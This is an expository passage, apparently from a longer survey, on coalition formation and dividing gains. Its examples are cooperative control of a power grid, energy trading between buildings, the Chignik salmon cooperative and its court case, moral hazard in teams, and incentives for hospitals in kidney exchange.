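A merger can also raise costs for outsiders, whom the two merging groups leave out of their forecasts. If cooperation costs are high enough, only mergers with a large predicted saving go ahead. Fele and colleagues prove that these costs can be set so that a merger never raises the total cost for the whole grid.

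### The five-area grid

The simulated grid had five areas, each with its own power station, and transmission lines connected some of the areas. A sudden change in demand pushes the frequency of the current away from its normal value and causes unplanned flows of power between areas. The controllers acted to limit both effects. They updated their actions every second and planned five seconds ahead. A coalition of *n* areas had a cooperation cost of *c* × *n*², while an area by itself had none.

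Fele and colleagues ran 200 simulations covering two scenarios. In the first, every area could generate enough power for itself. With *c* at 0.001, the average coalition had only 1.2 members, roughly the average for one pair and three separate areas. Even so, the measure of frequency deviation improved by about 18 per cent compared with no cooperation, and the measure of unplanned transfers improved by about 31 per cent.

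In the second scenario, Areas 2, 3 and 5 had limited generating capacity, and Area 3 could fall 10 per cent short of its own demand. Only coalition members could plan transfers, so the shortage gave Area 3 a lasting reason to join a coalition, and the coalitions changed less often. Areas 4 and 5 supplied the missing power when *c* was 0.001, and Areas 2 and 5 supplied it when *c* was 0.0005. Frequency deviation again fell by about 18 per cent, but transfers rose by 5 per cent because Area 3 needed them to meet its demand.

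To study the side payments, Fele and colleagues kept all five areas in the grand coalition and left out cooperation costs. The table shows each area's control cost in the first scenario.

| | Area 1 | Area 2 | Area 3 | Area 4 | Area 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate control | 0.424 | 0.365 | 0.136 | 0.057 | 0.143 |
| Joint control, before payments | **0.433** | 0.268 | 0.080 | 0.052 | 0.101 |
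| After the method's side payments | 0.359 | 0.329 | 0.085 | 0.054 | 0.110 |
| Shapley value | 0.353 | 0.333 | 0.085 | 0.052 | 0.112 |

Joint control cut the total cost by 17 per cent, from 1.125 to 0.934, but raised Area 1's cost by 0.009. Side payments to Area 1, mostly from Area 2, more than made up for this. Area 1 ended up with about a third of the total saving, and every area did better than it would have alone. The Shapley value gives almost the same division, which suggests that much of the saving depends on Area 1. To calculate it, the researchers had to evaluate all 32 possible subgroups at every time step, whereas the method checked ten chosen at random.

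These figures come from areas that were not allowed to leave. When the areas could choose, and cooperation costs were large enough to matter, some areas had higher costs than they would have had alone, especially in the first scenario. Side payments reduced these excess costs, most clearly for Area 1. But the controllers agree on payments using forecast savings, and Fele and colleagues leave the gap between forecast and actual savings for later work.

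### Searching for the best grouping

Controllers that test merging only two coalitions at a time may never reach the best grouping. In computer science, coalition structure generation is the search for the way to divide agents into coalitions that gives the highest total value. If merging always helped, the best grouping would be the grand coalition, which includes every agent. Cooperation costs can make a different grouping better. On the simulated grid, these costs would be 25*c* for the grand coalition and 8*c* for two pairs and a single area.

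There are 52 ways to group five areas into coalitions and 115,975 ways to group ten. In *Coalition structure generation with worst case guarantees*, Sandholm, Larson and colleagues (1999) asked how many of these groupings a search must examine to guarantee anything about the quality of its answer.

Ten agents can form only 1,023 coalitions, and each coalition of up to eight members appears in more than one grouping. A search that skips a coalition might miss one worth more than all the others combined, so any guarantee requires seeing every coalition at least once. The quickest way to do this is to examine the grand coalition and the 511 ways of splitting ten agents into two groups. Those 512 groupings are 0.44 per cent of the total, and Sandholm and colleagues proved that no other selection of 512 or fewer gives a guarantee.

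The best of the 512 groupings is guaranteed to be worth at least a tenth of the best grouping overall. The best grouping overall contains at most ten coalitions, so one of them must provide at least a tenth of its value. That coalition also appears in one of the 512 groupings, and the agents outside it cannot lower the total because the proof assumes that no coalition has a negative value. Controllers that compare costs would therefore first have to restate them as savings.

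A guarantee of a tenth is weak, but the search cannot improve it without examining more groupings. Suppose each agent is worth 1 alone and every larger coalition is worth nothing. The best grouping leaves everyone alone and is worth 10, while the best of the 512 groupings examined so far is worth 1. Examining the grouping that leaves everyone alone doubles the guarantee to a fifth, because the worst case is now five pairs worth 1 each when the best grouping examined is worth 1. Sandholm and colleagues' search then works through groupings with nine coalitions, eight coalitions and so on. For ten agents, their formula gives the following guarantees.

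| Groupings examined | Share of all groupings | Guaranteed share of the best value |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.44% | One tenth |
| 513 | 0.44% | One fifth |
| 1,308 | 1.1% | One third |
| 30,015 | 26% | One half |

With 20 agents, the first guarantee requires checking only 0.000001 per cent of the possible groupings, but that is still 524,288 groupings, and the number doubles with each added agent. The guaranteed value also falls to a twentieth of the best possible value.

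The grid controllers start separately and merge into larger coalitions. A search in that order gives no guarantee on the quality of its result until it has covered every grouping, because it reaches the grand coalition, which contains every controller, last. Sandholm and colleagues advise negotiators to start with the grand coalition, then consider splits into two groups, then everyone alone, and only then mergers. Their result assumes that a coalition's value does not depend on what outsiders do, which is at best approximately true on a linked grid.

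If the value of every coalition is known, a computer can find the best grouping without examining every possible grouping. It finds the best way to split each small coalition first, then reuses those answers for larger ones. The number of steps grows roughly as 3 to the power of the number of agents. *Subspace-Focused Search Method for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that reduces the work by skipping coalition sizes it does not need to split. In the worst case, it finds the best grouping of 20 agents in about one second and of 22 agents in 7.9 seconds, but the number of steps still grows at the same rate.

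For ten controllers, the search is no longer an obstacle, and most of the computation goes into filling in the table of values. Each of the 1,023 entries requires solving a control problem, and the entries change with the state of the grid.

*Partitioning techniques for non-centralized predictive control* (Riccardi, Laurenti and De Schutter, 2025) reviews many of the ways engineers have found to avoid the full table. Controllers on an irrigation canal chose from a short list of groupings prepared in advance. In a simulated network of 37 mobile-phone base stations, controllers considered only groupings that differed from the current one by a single link. For a solar power plant, researchers trained neural networks to estimate the value of trades between controllers and the resulting control actions. This cut computing time by up to 99 per cent, but the networks cannot guarantee that the plant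 stays within its operating limits.

### Merging without sharing private data

The merger test in the grid study requires each pair of groups to have a model of how they affect each other. *Coalition Formation with Limited Information Sharing for Local Energy Management* (Rickard, Falugi and Kerrigan, 2026) replaces it with a test that needs much less information. The paper studies buildings that generate electricity, store it in batteries and trade with the grid. The grid charges more for electricity than it pays for it, so a building that is buying can save money by trading with one that is selling.

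To test a merger, the buildings compare only the trades they already plan to make with the grid. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one building plans to buy 3 kilowatt-hours while another plans to sell 2, and the grid charges 30 cents per kilowatt-hour and pays 10. By exchanging 2 kilowatt-hours directly, they save 40 cents between them. They might save more by also changing when they charge their batteries, but they don't need to calculate that yet, because the best joint plan must save at least as much as matching their existing plans.

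The buildings form new coalitions at every time step and dissolve any that would cost more in that step than operating separately. Rickard and colleagues prove that total cost is then never higher than if the buildings operated separately, as long as the buildings know their current demand and generation. They tested the method on recorded data from ten buildings over one day, with at most six buildings in a coalition.

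| | Mean cost per building (euros) | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Each building alone | 496 | 17 seconds |
| Coalitions based on planned grid trades | 489 | 1.1 hours |
| Coalitions based on full information | 478 | 17.6 hours |
| One central controller | 475 | 14.1 hours |

The method saved a third as much as central control could. It did much worse in a separate test that planned a single day for 70 buildings, with coalitions of up to seven. It saved 7 euros per building in that test, while coalitions with full information saved 82.

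The guarantee covers the total but not each building, because members of a coalition trade with each other at a price of zero. In the invented example, the buyer saves 60 cents and the seller loses the 20 cents the grid would have paid. The seller is in the same position as Area 1 before compensation. A price between 10 and 30 cents would leave neither worse off, but Rickard and colleagues leave internal prices for future work.

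### Truthful costs and enforced payments

Fele and colleagues assume that the controllers use true costs and that money can move freely between them. Either assumption may not hold if the areas belong to rival companies. With an equal split of the savings, controller A in the first invented example could pay 5 instead of 7 by reporting a stand-alone cost of 6 instead of 10.

The payments also need enforcement. If A accepts the extra control cost before B pays, A risks not being paid, like a farmer who clears the ditch before collecting the money. A can limit its loss by leaving at the next bargaining time, but leaving does not recover what it has already lost. Sandholm and colleagues object more broadly to methods that reach a division by repeated transfers, because an agent may be able to get a better result for itself by departing from the prescribed steps.

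One proposed safeguard applies to the search for a good grouping. Each agent searches an assigned share of the groupings and reports the best one it finds. A randomly chosen agent then searches another agent's share again and collects a fine from that agent if it finds a better grouping. Checking would never earn a fine if every agent always searched properly, but agents would have little reason to search properly if nobody checked, so in equilibrium they search properly and check only some of the time. A larger fine makes careful search more likely and checking less necessary, but someone must be able to collect it. The safeguard also assumes that everyone already knows each coalition's value, so it checks only the search.

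## An Alaskan salmon cooperative that paid members not to fish

The salmon boats at Chignik, a remote fishery on the Alaska Peninsula, mostly got in one another's way. About 100 people held permits to fish there, and nearly all their income came from sockeye salmon. The sockeye swim through a shallow lagoon, two miles wide and six miles long, to reach the lakes where they spawn. State managers open and close the fishery during the summer to let enough salmon through, which largely determines how many the fleet can catch.

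So when one boat caught more, the others caught less, but each owner paid the full cost of competing. Knapp reports in *The Chignik Salmon Cooperative* that the average boat's engine grew from 392 to 500 horsepower between 1990 and 2001. In 1997 and 1998, the fleet used an average of 46 boats to land 100,000 to 150,000 pounds of sockeye from the lagoon in a day. A cooperative later landed the same amount in a day with 16 boats.

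During strikes over prices, a few boats had fished for the whole fleet and landed large volumes, so the permit holders had good reason to think they needed fewer boats. As the value of the catch fell in the 1990s, they discussed forming a cooperative by private contract, but they could not agree on how to divide the profit. Those with the largest catches wanted shares based on past catches, and others wanted equal shares. A lot of money depended on the choice, because earnings varied widely. In 2001 the nine highest earners grossed an average of $227,000 each, while the 42 lowest averaged $50,000.

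### Why sharing the whole catch weakens effort

Pooling the catch ends the race to fish, since no member gains by catching a fish before a partner does. But it can also lead members to work too little because, as Olson argued, each bears the full burden of its own work and receives only a share of the benefit.

In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmstrom (1982) studied teams whose members divide the whole output among themselves and bear the cost of their own effort. Members can observe the total output but not how hard each of them worked. Effort is efficient when it gives the largest surplus, which is output minus everybody's effort costs. Holmstrom proved that no rule for dividing the output makes efficient effort an equilibrium, where no member gains by changing only its own effort.

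Effort is efficient only if each member keeps working until their last unit of effort costs as much as it adds to output. A self-interested member stops earlier, when the last unit costs as much as their own share of what it adds. The two stopping points coincide only if every member receives the full value of what their last unit adds, which is impossible with two or more members because their shares add up to one.

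Suppose a team has four members who share output equally. Output equals their total effort, and an effort of *e* costs a member *e*²/2. At the margin, a unit of effort adds 1 to output and costs *e*, so the efficient level is 1 each. Output is then 4, total effort costs are 2, and the surplus is 2. But each member receives only a quarter of the output it adds, so it stops at an effort of ¼. Output falls to 1, total effort costs fall to 0.125, and the surplus falls to 0.875. Each member ends up with about 0.22 instead of 0.5.

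All four would be better off if they kept a promise to work at the efficient level. But if the other three keep it, a member who cuts its effort to ¼ receives a quarter of 3.25, spends 0.03 on effort and ends up with 0.78.

Unequal shares make matters worse. If one member receives the entire output, it works at the efficient level while the others do nothing, and the surplus is only 0.5. For any fixed shares that add up to 1, the surplus is

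*1 − ½ Σ (share)²*,

which is largest when the shares are equal. Side payments between members do not help either, since they only redivide the output.

This argument assumes that pay changes smoothly with output, but a team could adopt a rule that cuts pay sharply when output dips. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border 2004), a set of notes on Holmstrom's paper, gives a proof that also covers such rules. Suppose one of the four members slackens just enough to lower output from 4 to 3.99. At the efficient level, this saves that member about 0.01 in effort. Nobody can tell who slackened, so to deter all four, the team has to cut each member's pay by at least that much, or at least about 0.04 in total. But output has fallen by only 0.01, and because the members divide all the output among themselves, their total pay also falls by only 0.01.

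### Withholding everyone's pay

The members can solve this problem by making their total pay fall by more than output does. Suppose each of the four receives 1 if output reaches 4, and nothing if it falls short. A member who slackens then saves at most 0.5 in effort but loses 1 in pay, so efficient effort is an equilibrium. Holmstrom saw this as an advantage of firms over partnerships, because an owner who does not do the work can keep the pay that workers forfeit, while partners who share everything have nobody to forfeit it to.

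The penalty is fragile, as Rasmusen (1987) points out in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*. If one member works less and output falls to 3.25, all four would rather cancel the contract and share the output than throw it away. A member who expects the group to share it will work less, because the member's payoff is then 0.78 instead of 0.5.

The team could promise the forfeited output to an outsider, who would insist on enforcing the contract. But the outsider would also profit if the team failed. In the example, the outsider could pay one member slightly more than 0.5 to do no work, then collect the 3 that the others produced.

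Even if everyone believes in the penalty, each member also has to trust the others to work. If the other three do nothing, the fourth would need an effort of 4, at a cost of 8, to earn its payment of 1. So there is a second equilibrium in which nobody works.

The theorem has exceptions. Holmstrom assumed that members do not mind risk, but Rasmusen showed that members who do mind it can sometimes reach efficient effort while still dividing everything among themselves. Under his "massacre" contract, if output falls short, one member drawn at random collects all of it plus a fine from each of the others. This deters slacking if the members dislike risk enough or can pay large enough fines. *Joint Production in Teams* covers teams that can measure their output in more than one way. For four members who each choose one kind of effort, two separate measures are typically enough to make an efficient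 rule possible.

Salmon fishers could hardly use a penalty based on a target. These models assume that output depends only on effort, but a salmon harvest also depends on the size of the run, which changes from year to year. At Chignik, the total sockeye harvest fell by 29 per cent in 2004, and under a fixed target the crews might have lost all their pay however hard they worked.

### A separate share of the catch

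To get around the quarrel over profits, the director of the fishers' association suggested that the state set aside part of the catch for a voluntary cooperative with equal shares. Anyone who preferred to compete could fish for the rest at separate times. Without a separate share, independent boats could have caught whatever the cooperative's idle boats left in the water. The Alaska Board of Fisheries, a citizens' board that makes the state's fishing rules, adopted the plan in January 2002.

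For each member, the cooperative received 0.9 per cent of the sockeye catch, or 1 per cent if at least 85 joined. Knapp gives the following figures for the cooperative's four seasons.

| | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 77 | 77 | 87 | 76 |
| Independent permit holders | 22 | 24 | 13 | 23 |
| Cooperative's share of the catch | 69.3% | 69.3% | 87.0% | 68.4% |
| Share per member | 0.90% | 0.90% | 1.00% | 0.90% |
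| Share per independent | 1.40% | 1.28% | 1.00% | 1.37% |
| Dividend per member | $28,000 | $27,850 | $15,000 | – |

Each member added 0.9 per cent of the catch to the cooperative's share instead of 1 per cent, so the 77 members in 2002 left an extra 7.7 per cent to the independents. This worked like a side payment worth roughly $16,000 to each independent. The board gave the independents more fish because it had expected fishers with large catches to stay out of the cooperative.

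Independents lost their extra share once 85 people joined the cooperative. Under the 2002 rules, with 100 permit holders, each independent would have been left with 1.53 per cent of the catch if 84 people joined, and 1 per cent if 85 did. A fisher deciding whether to join therefore had to guess what the others would do.

Deacon, Parker and Costello (2013), in *Reforming Fisheries*, modelled who would join the cooperative and how each group would fish, then tested the predictions against data from the fishery. As the model predicted, the cooperative attracted the least skilled fishers. A rough calculation shows why. Every member received a dividend of $28,000 in 2002, including those who did not fish. At the average costs that Knapp reports, a fisher who competed would have had to land about $87,000 worth of salmon to keep $28,000 after paying for crew, fuel, food, insurance, repairs and taxes.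 Many permit holders had been landing much less than that.

### Most members stay ashore

The cooperative hired some of its own members to do the fishing. In 2002, 44 members applied and it chose 18, preferring those who knew the lagoon, had good equipment and worked well with others. It hired other members to run tenders, the boats that carry the catch to the processing plant. A harvester who fished all season received $47,000 on top of the dividend. The cooperative paid for fuel and insurance, and the harvester paid for the crew, food and repairs.

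Sales in 2002 brought in about $52,900 per member after tax. The cooperative spent $12,600 of this on harvesting, $5,500 on tendering and $6,800 on everything else, which left the $28,000 dividend. In effect, idle members lent their permits to the cooperative and received a little over half of the revenue those permits brought in.

Holmstrom's theorem did not rule out this arrangement, because the cooperative did not rely on equal shares to make anyone fish. Most members did not fish, so they had no effort to withhold. Those who did fish had separate contracts, and with fewer than 20 boats delivering to its tenders, the cooperative could see what each one brought in. It also had more than twice as many applicants as places, so it could replace a harvester who did poor work. The flat fee gave harvesters no reward for catching extra fish, but the cooperative's allocation limited its catch anyway,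 and it needed only to land those fish cheaply and in good condition.

By 2004 the contracts paid harvesters $60,000 plus a bonus that depended on the size of the dividend. The bonus was a weak incentive by Holmstrom's reasoning, because a harvester who saved the cooperative $87 raised each of the 87 members' dividends by only $1.

The cooperative did face the problem of shared rewards in its own management. Three directors did most of the work of managing the fleet, selling the fish and running the organisation. It paid them bonuses totalling $42,000 in 2002, then raised total bonuses to $71,000 in 2003, when it recognised that it could not depend on so much voluntary work.

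### What happened to costs, timing and quality

Between 1980 and 2001, at least 85 permit holders fished every year, and usually 98 or more. In the cooperative's first three seasons the number fell to 41, 43 and 32, counting both groups. Knapp estimates that this cut costs by the equivalent of 46 per cent of the catch's value in 2002, 40 per cent in 2003 and 62 per cent in 2004. About 20 percentage points of each figure come from crews' pay and food. The owners saved that money, but the fishery lost 130 to 150 crew jobs. Permit holders disagreed about whether local people would have filled those jobs.

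These estimates assume that 85 boats would have fished without the cooperative, which may be too many. Only 48 permit holders fished in 2006, the first season after the cooperative ended. If 48 had fished in 2002, the cooperative would have removed 7 boats that year instead of 44. However, 2006 is an imperfect guide, because many boats had been idle for four years and needed expensive repairs before they could fish.

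Deacon and colleagues estimate that the cooperative raised the fishery's rent, the income left after costs, by at least 33 per cent. An earlier version of their study, *Overcoming the common pool problem through voluntary cooperation*, estimated a gain of at least 25 per cent.

Deacon, Parker and Costello found in *Improving Efficiency by Assigning Harvest Rights to Fishery Cooperatives* that the cooperative also concentrated fishing among its most efficient members and fished closer to port than the independents did. Its fleet manager described how fishing changed once nobody had to race. In the old fishery, a boat would set its net four or five times on a rising tide and catch 200 or 300 salmon each time. A cooperative boat could wait for low tide, when the salmon crowded into a single channel, and take 3,000 to 5,000 in one haul.

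Before the cooperative, state managers could control the catch only by starting and stopping a fleet of up to 100 boats. Now they could ask the cooperative for a particular number of fish, and it would catch that number and stop. So the managers let it fish continuously, at a slower rate and for longer periods, which gave the processing plants a steadier supply. But the independents fished far fewer days than before.

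Quality improved because crews moved the salmon straight from the net into the tender, which reduced bruising. The cooperative also tried keeping fish alive until the plant could process them, using equipment adapted from salmon farms.

### Who gained and who lost

The clearest winners were the permit holders who would otherwise have earned nothing. Knapp guesses that about 15 would not have fished in 2002. Their dividends would have come to $420,000, or 9 per cent of the value of the catch. Among those who did fish, most of the 36 lowest earners would have been lucky to break even.

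Supporters argued that people who had spent decades in the fishery, and had paid for boats and permits, deserved a return even when prices were low. One 58-year-old supporter had fished for 50 years and could no longer keep a crew. An opponent called the cooperative "something of a welfare program" for people who held permits but rarely used them. In a survey of 88 permit holders after the first season, 70 per cent felt positive about the change and 15 per cent felt very negative. Members generally said it had made them better off, while independents generally said it had made them worse off.

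State analysts checked whether the independents had lost fish. The independents' average past share of the catch was higher than the members', but no higher than the 1.40 per cent each independent received in 2002. The board concluded that the cooperative had not significantly harmed the independents as a group. That conclusion is reasonable for 2002 but less so for 2004, when their average share fell to 1 per cent. It is also little guide to how particular fishers fared. With fewer days on the water, a boat could lose much more of its season to an engine failure. Some independents had traditionally fished outside the lagoon, where they now had less time to search and fewer tenders to collect their catch.

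Trident Seafoods, which owned one of the two local processing plants, lost too. The cooperative sold nearly all its salmon to the other plant, and Trident's plant closed after the 2003 season. Trident backed the campaign to end the cooperative.

### The court case

Michael Grunert, a high-earning fisher who had stayed out of the cooperative, sued in April 2002, and a second permit holder joined him. The lower court upheld the cooperative, but the Alaska Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Grunert v. State* (2005).

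The majority accepted that the Board of Fisheries could pursue economic goals. But Alaska issues fishing permits under the Limited Entry Act, and the majority read that law as reserving them for individuals who fish themselves. The cooperative let members stay ashore while others caught their quota, which in the majority's view turned a personal licence into a share in an organisation. The majority also held that the board could divide salmon between fisheries but not within one. The two groups at Chignik counted as one fishery because they caught the same fish in the same place with the same type of net.

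Justice Carpeneti dissented, arguing that the Limited Entry Act, by its own terms, does not limit the board's powers, and that every member had qualified for a permit in the usual way. In an earlier case about herring, the court had let the board favour small boats over larger ones within one fishery. The Act also aims to keep commercial fishing economically healthy, and a study before the board's decision predicted that a cooperative would cut the cost of harvesting sockeye by 80 per cent and raise permit holders' average net income by 140 per cent. As for members who lived off other people's work, Carpeneti pointed out that those who fished received extra pay for it under contracts they had all accepted.

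The board tried to rescue the cooperative in May 2005 with an emergency rule that required each member to make at least ten deliveries of salmon. The court allowed one more season under this rule while it considered the change. In *State v. Grunert* (2006), the Alaska Supreme Court rejected the new version too, because a member who made ten deliveries received the same profit as one who made more, and so still gained from the work of others. The court was objecting to the way the cooperative saved money, which was by letting most members stay ashore.

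The cooperative failed because of the state regulation that gave it a share of the catch, not because of the agreement among its members. Three quarters or more of the permit holders joined every year, and their contracts were enforceable in court. But opponents outside the coalition could challenge the regulation, and the court repeated that only the legislature could authorise such a scheme. By 2007 the legislature had not done so, which Knapp attributes to a lack of political support.

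The number of boats fishing at Chignik rose only slightly after the cooperative ended. About half of the permit holders still did not fish, even though nobody was paying them to stay ashore anymore.

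## Hospitals that hold patients back from kidney exchanges

The Chignik cooperative paid its members cash to leave their boats ashore. Hospitals that exchange kidneys need another way to reward a member for giving something up, because the United States and almost every other country ban payment for organs.

Kidney exchange helps patients who have a willing donor but cannot accept that donor's kidney, because of its blood type or because their immune system would attack it. Two patient-donor pairs can swap, with each donor giving to the other pair's patient. Three pairs can also exchange in a circle. Surgeons do all the operations in a swap or circle at once so that no donor gives a kidney before their own patient receives one, and the number of surgical teams needed usually limits circles to three pairs. An exchange can also start with an altruistic donor, who gives to a stranger. That patient's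 donor then gives to the next patient, and so on, forming a chain. No pair in a chain has to give a kidney before receiving one, so the operations can be months apart.

A larger pool contains more possible swaps, which matters most for patients whose immune systems would reject nearly any kidney. The first US exchange, in 2000, involved two pairs at one hospital in Rhode Island. National platforms now collect pairs from many hospitals and use software to choose the exchanges. Demand still far exceeds supply. A record 49,249 adults joined the US kidney waiting list in 2024, according to the OPTN/SRTR annual report on the national transplant system. Surgeons performed 27,573 kidney transplants in 2025, 6,521 of them from living donors, according to *U.S. surpasses 49,000 organ transplants while deceased organ donations dip*, from the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS).

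The hospitals are the members of this coalition because they decide which pairs to enrol. Each cares mainly about its own patients and pays for its own testing, staff time and platform fees.

### Three pairs at two hospitals

Suppose hospital A has two pairs, a1 and a2, which can swap with each other, and hospital B has one pair, b1, which can swap with a2. Only one of these swaps can go ahead, and either gives two transplants, so software that maximises the number of transplants ranks them equally. But A gets two transplants from the first swap and only one from the second. If the software chooses at random, A gets 1.5 transplants on average by enrolling both pairs, whereas it is certain to get 2 by arranging the swap itself.

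No transplants are lost in this example if A does so. Some are lost when A's donors could have helped more patients elsewhere, which is common because of blood types. Type O donors can give to patients of any blood type, but type O patients can receive only from type O donors. A pair with a type A patient and a type O donor is easy to match. Such pairs are scarce because they need an exchange only if the patient's immune system rejects that particular donor. Pairs with a type O patient and a type A donor are hard to match, and there are many of them. If a hospital swaps two easy pairs with each other, two patients get kidneys, whereas four patients get them if each easy pair swaps with a hard pair.

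### Guaranteeing each hospital what it could do alone

A platform could promise every hospital at least as many transplants as the hospital could arrange alone. This is individual rationality, measured in transplants instead of money. In *Free riding and participation in large scale, multi-hospital kidney exchange*, Ashlagi and Roth (2014) calculated how much this promise would reduce the total number of transplants.

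The guarantee does not reduce the total number of transplants if the platform uses only two-way swaps. The software can start from each hospital's internal swaps and then look for ways to add transplants. It may change who swaps with whom, but it never drops a patient already included. With two-way swaps, this method always reaches the largest possible total. In the example, the guarantee only settles the tie in favour of a1 and a2.

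With three-way exchanges, the guarantee can halve the number of transplants. Suppose hospital A has three pairs that can exchange in a circle, giving three transplants. Two of these pairs could instead each join a different circle with two pairs from other hospitals, giving six transplants. A would then get two transplants instead of three, so the guarantee rules this out. Ashlagi and Roth proved that the guarantee never loses more than half of the possible transplants in three-way exchanges. If circles can contain up to *k* pairs, it can reduce the total to 1/(*k* − 1) of what is possible.

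Such cases are rare in a large pool. Ashlagi and Roth showed that when there are many hospitals of moderate size, the guarantee reduces the number of transplants by only about 1 per cent. They also simulated pools with an average of ten pairs per hospital and circles of up to three pairs. The table gives the average number of transplants.

| Hospitals | All pairs enrolled, no guarantee | All pairs enrolled, with guarantee | Hospitals keep what they can match |
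|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.4 | 51.7 | 44.8 |
| 12 | 64.2 | 63.4 | 55.3 |
| 14 | 76.7 | 75.9 | 66.2 |
| 16 | 88.8 | 88.1 | 76.9 |

The guarantee reduces the number of transplants by less than one in each pool, while withholding reduces it by between 7 and 12. A platform that refuses the guarantee therefore risks losing many more transplants than it saves.

### Why a guarantee does not secure full reporting

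Under the guarantee, a hospital does no worse by enrolling all its pairs than by staying out. But it can also enroll some pairs and hold back others. For example, a hospital might have one easy pair and two hard pairs, in a pool with three easy pairs and six hard pairs in total. Any easy pair can swap with any hard pair.

If the hospital enrols all three pairs, the guarantee covers its easy pair and one hard pair. Its other hard pair competes with four others for the two remaining places, so the hospital expects 2.4 transplants. If it enrols only its hard pairs, the platform has two easy pairs and draws two of the six hard pairs to match with them. The hospital can then match its easy pair with any hard pair of its own that was not drawn. It gets three transplants if the platform drew exactly one of its hard pairs and two otherwise, or 2.53 on average. The hospital therefore expects more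 transplants if it withholds its easy pair, even though the platform keeps its guarantee.

Alvin Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver had shown in 2007 that no rule avoids this problem in every pool, even when only two-way swaps are allowed. An example with seven pairs in a row, each able to swap only with its neighbours, shows why. Hospital A has the first, fourth, fifth and sixth pairs, and hospital B has the second, third and seventh. At most three swaps are possible, so at least one pair is left unmatched.

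A can avoid being the loser by swapping its fifth and sixth pairs internally and enrolling the other two. The best matching of the enrolled pairs then includes both of A's, so A gets 4 transplants. If A enrols all its pairs, B can do the same by keeping its second and third pairs, which gives it 3. Full reporting would be worthwhile for both only if the platform could give them 7 transplants in total, but only 6 are possible. Choosing the loser by lottery does not help, because the expected total is still 6. Ashlagi and Roth proved that if a rule has the guarantee and always makes full reporting the best choice, it cannot ensure more than half of the possible transplants, or seven eighths if it uses lotteries.

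They proposed a less demanding rule, the bonus mechanism, which rewards hospitals for enrolling easy pairs by giving their hard pairs better odds. In the previous example, it reserves a place for one of the hospital's hard pairs but keeps both of the hospital's tickets in the draw for the remaining places. The second hard pair's chance of a place rises from 40 to 60 per cent, and the hospital can expect 2.6 transplants from enrolling everyone, compared with 2.53 from withholding. In a large pool, a hospital has almost nothing to gain from withholding if the others report fully, and the mechanism loses only about 1 per cent of transplants.

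A hospital can gain by withholding pairs without finding the best set to withhold. In Ashlagi and Roth's simulations, hospitals gained under the usual matching rules by keeping every pair they could match themselves. *The Stackelberg Kidney Exchange Problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete* (2020) proves that the best set can be extremely hard to compute, even for a hospital that knows exactly what the others will do.

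*Incentive-Compatible Kidney Exchange in a Slightly Semi-Random Model* (2021) points out that a hospital partway along a chain could also pretend that a donor had backed out, then use that donor's kidney for its own patients. Some later mechanisms are therefore designed to be rejection-proof, which *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* (2025) defines to mean that no hospital can get transplants for more of its patients by refusing an exchange the platform proposes.

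### What US hospitals did

Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues measured the problem in *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* (2019). They matched records of every US kidney transplant from January 2008 to early December 2014 with those of the three largest platforms: the National Kidney Registry, the Alliance for Paired Donation and the UNOS pilot programme. By the end of the period, about 800 patients a year were getting kidneys through exchanges. Over the whole period, 62 per cent of exchange transplants took place within a single hospital and outside all three platforms.

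Many of these internal exchanges used scarce donors badly. In them, 22.8 per cent of kidneys from type O donors went to patients of another blood type, compared with 6.5 per cent at the National Kidney Registry. About half of the Registry's cases involved patients whose immune systems would reject more than 90 per cent of donors, so a type O kidney may have been their only chance. Almost none of the internal cases involved such patients.

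To estimate the total loss, Agarwal and colleagues simulated the Registry day by day, with pairs arriving, doctors turning down some proposed matches and patients leaving. A pool of the Registry's size produced 0.51 transplants per donor. The median hospital that ran its own exchanges had about nine donors a year, and a pool that small produced only 0.16. At that rate, the hospital would arrange between one and two transplants a year, when the same donors could produce between four and five in a large pool.

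If every exchange were as productive as the Registry, there would be about 500 more transplants a year. Agarwal and colleagues had no records of the pairs that hospitals never enrolled, so they inferred how many there were from the transplants each hospital performed. Their main estimate assumes that each hospital's pairs resembled the Registry's. Under more cautious assumptions, the loss is still at least 240 transplants a year. These estimates equal 30 to 63 per cent of the transplants that exchanges were producing.

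Most of this gain does not require all hospitals to join a single coalition. Doubling the Registry's size would raise its output per donor only from 0.51 to 0.55, so two or three large platforms could do nearly as well as one.

### Poor rewards and private costs

Agarwal and colleagues trace the loss to two causes. One is that a hospital's reward for enrolling a pair, a chance of a transplant for that patient, bears little relation to how many transplants the pair makes possible across the platform.

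| What the hospital enrols | Chance that the platform uses it | Extra transplants it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic donor, type O | 0.93 | 1.74 |
| Easy-to-match pair | 0.80 | 1.34 |
| Hard-to-match pair | 0.36 | 0.05 |

The figures for pairs are for patients who are not highly sensitised, so their immune systems would accept most donors. A hospital with two easy-to-match pairs that can swap with each other gets 2 transplants by keeping them and expects 1.6 by enrolling them. Enrolling them would add nearly 3 transplants to the platform's total. The hospital serves its own patients best by keeping the pairs, so this loss would occur even if hospitals cared only about their patients.

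The other cause is that hospitals pay the costs of taking part while patients and insurers get most of the benefit. The Registry charged about $10,000 a year plus $4,000 per transplant, and the hospital also had to pay for extra testing and coordination. These sums are small compared with the value of a transplant, which Agarwal and colleagues estimate at about $1.1 million, including the savings on dialysis. But a hospital receives only $100,000 to $160,000 for a transplant, and most of that pays for the operation. If a hospital values a transplant at $50,000 and enrolling a pair costs it $10,000, then enrolling the pair is as costly to the hospital as losing a fifth of a transplant.

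Costs explain why small hospitals are less likely to use the Registry. Only about 30 per cent of hospitals performing around 50 kidney transplants a year used it, compared with about 80 per cent of those performing 250. Withholding cannot explain this difference, because hospitals with few pairs can arrange few swaps internally and should be the keenest to join. For the same reason, guaranteeing small hospitals the transplants they could arrange alone would do little for them.

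Agarwal and colleagues could not measure how strongly hospitals respond to better rewards. Over the range of responses they considered, correcting the rewards would recover 55 to 120 transplants a year. That is well short of 240, so they recommend subsidising the costs as well. Insurers have reason to pay, since each transplant saves about $270,000 compared with dialysis.

### Points instead of money

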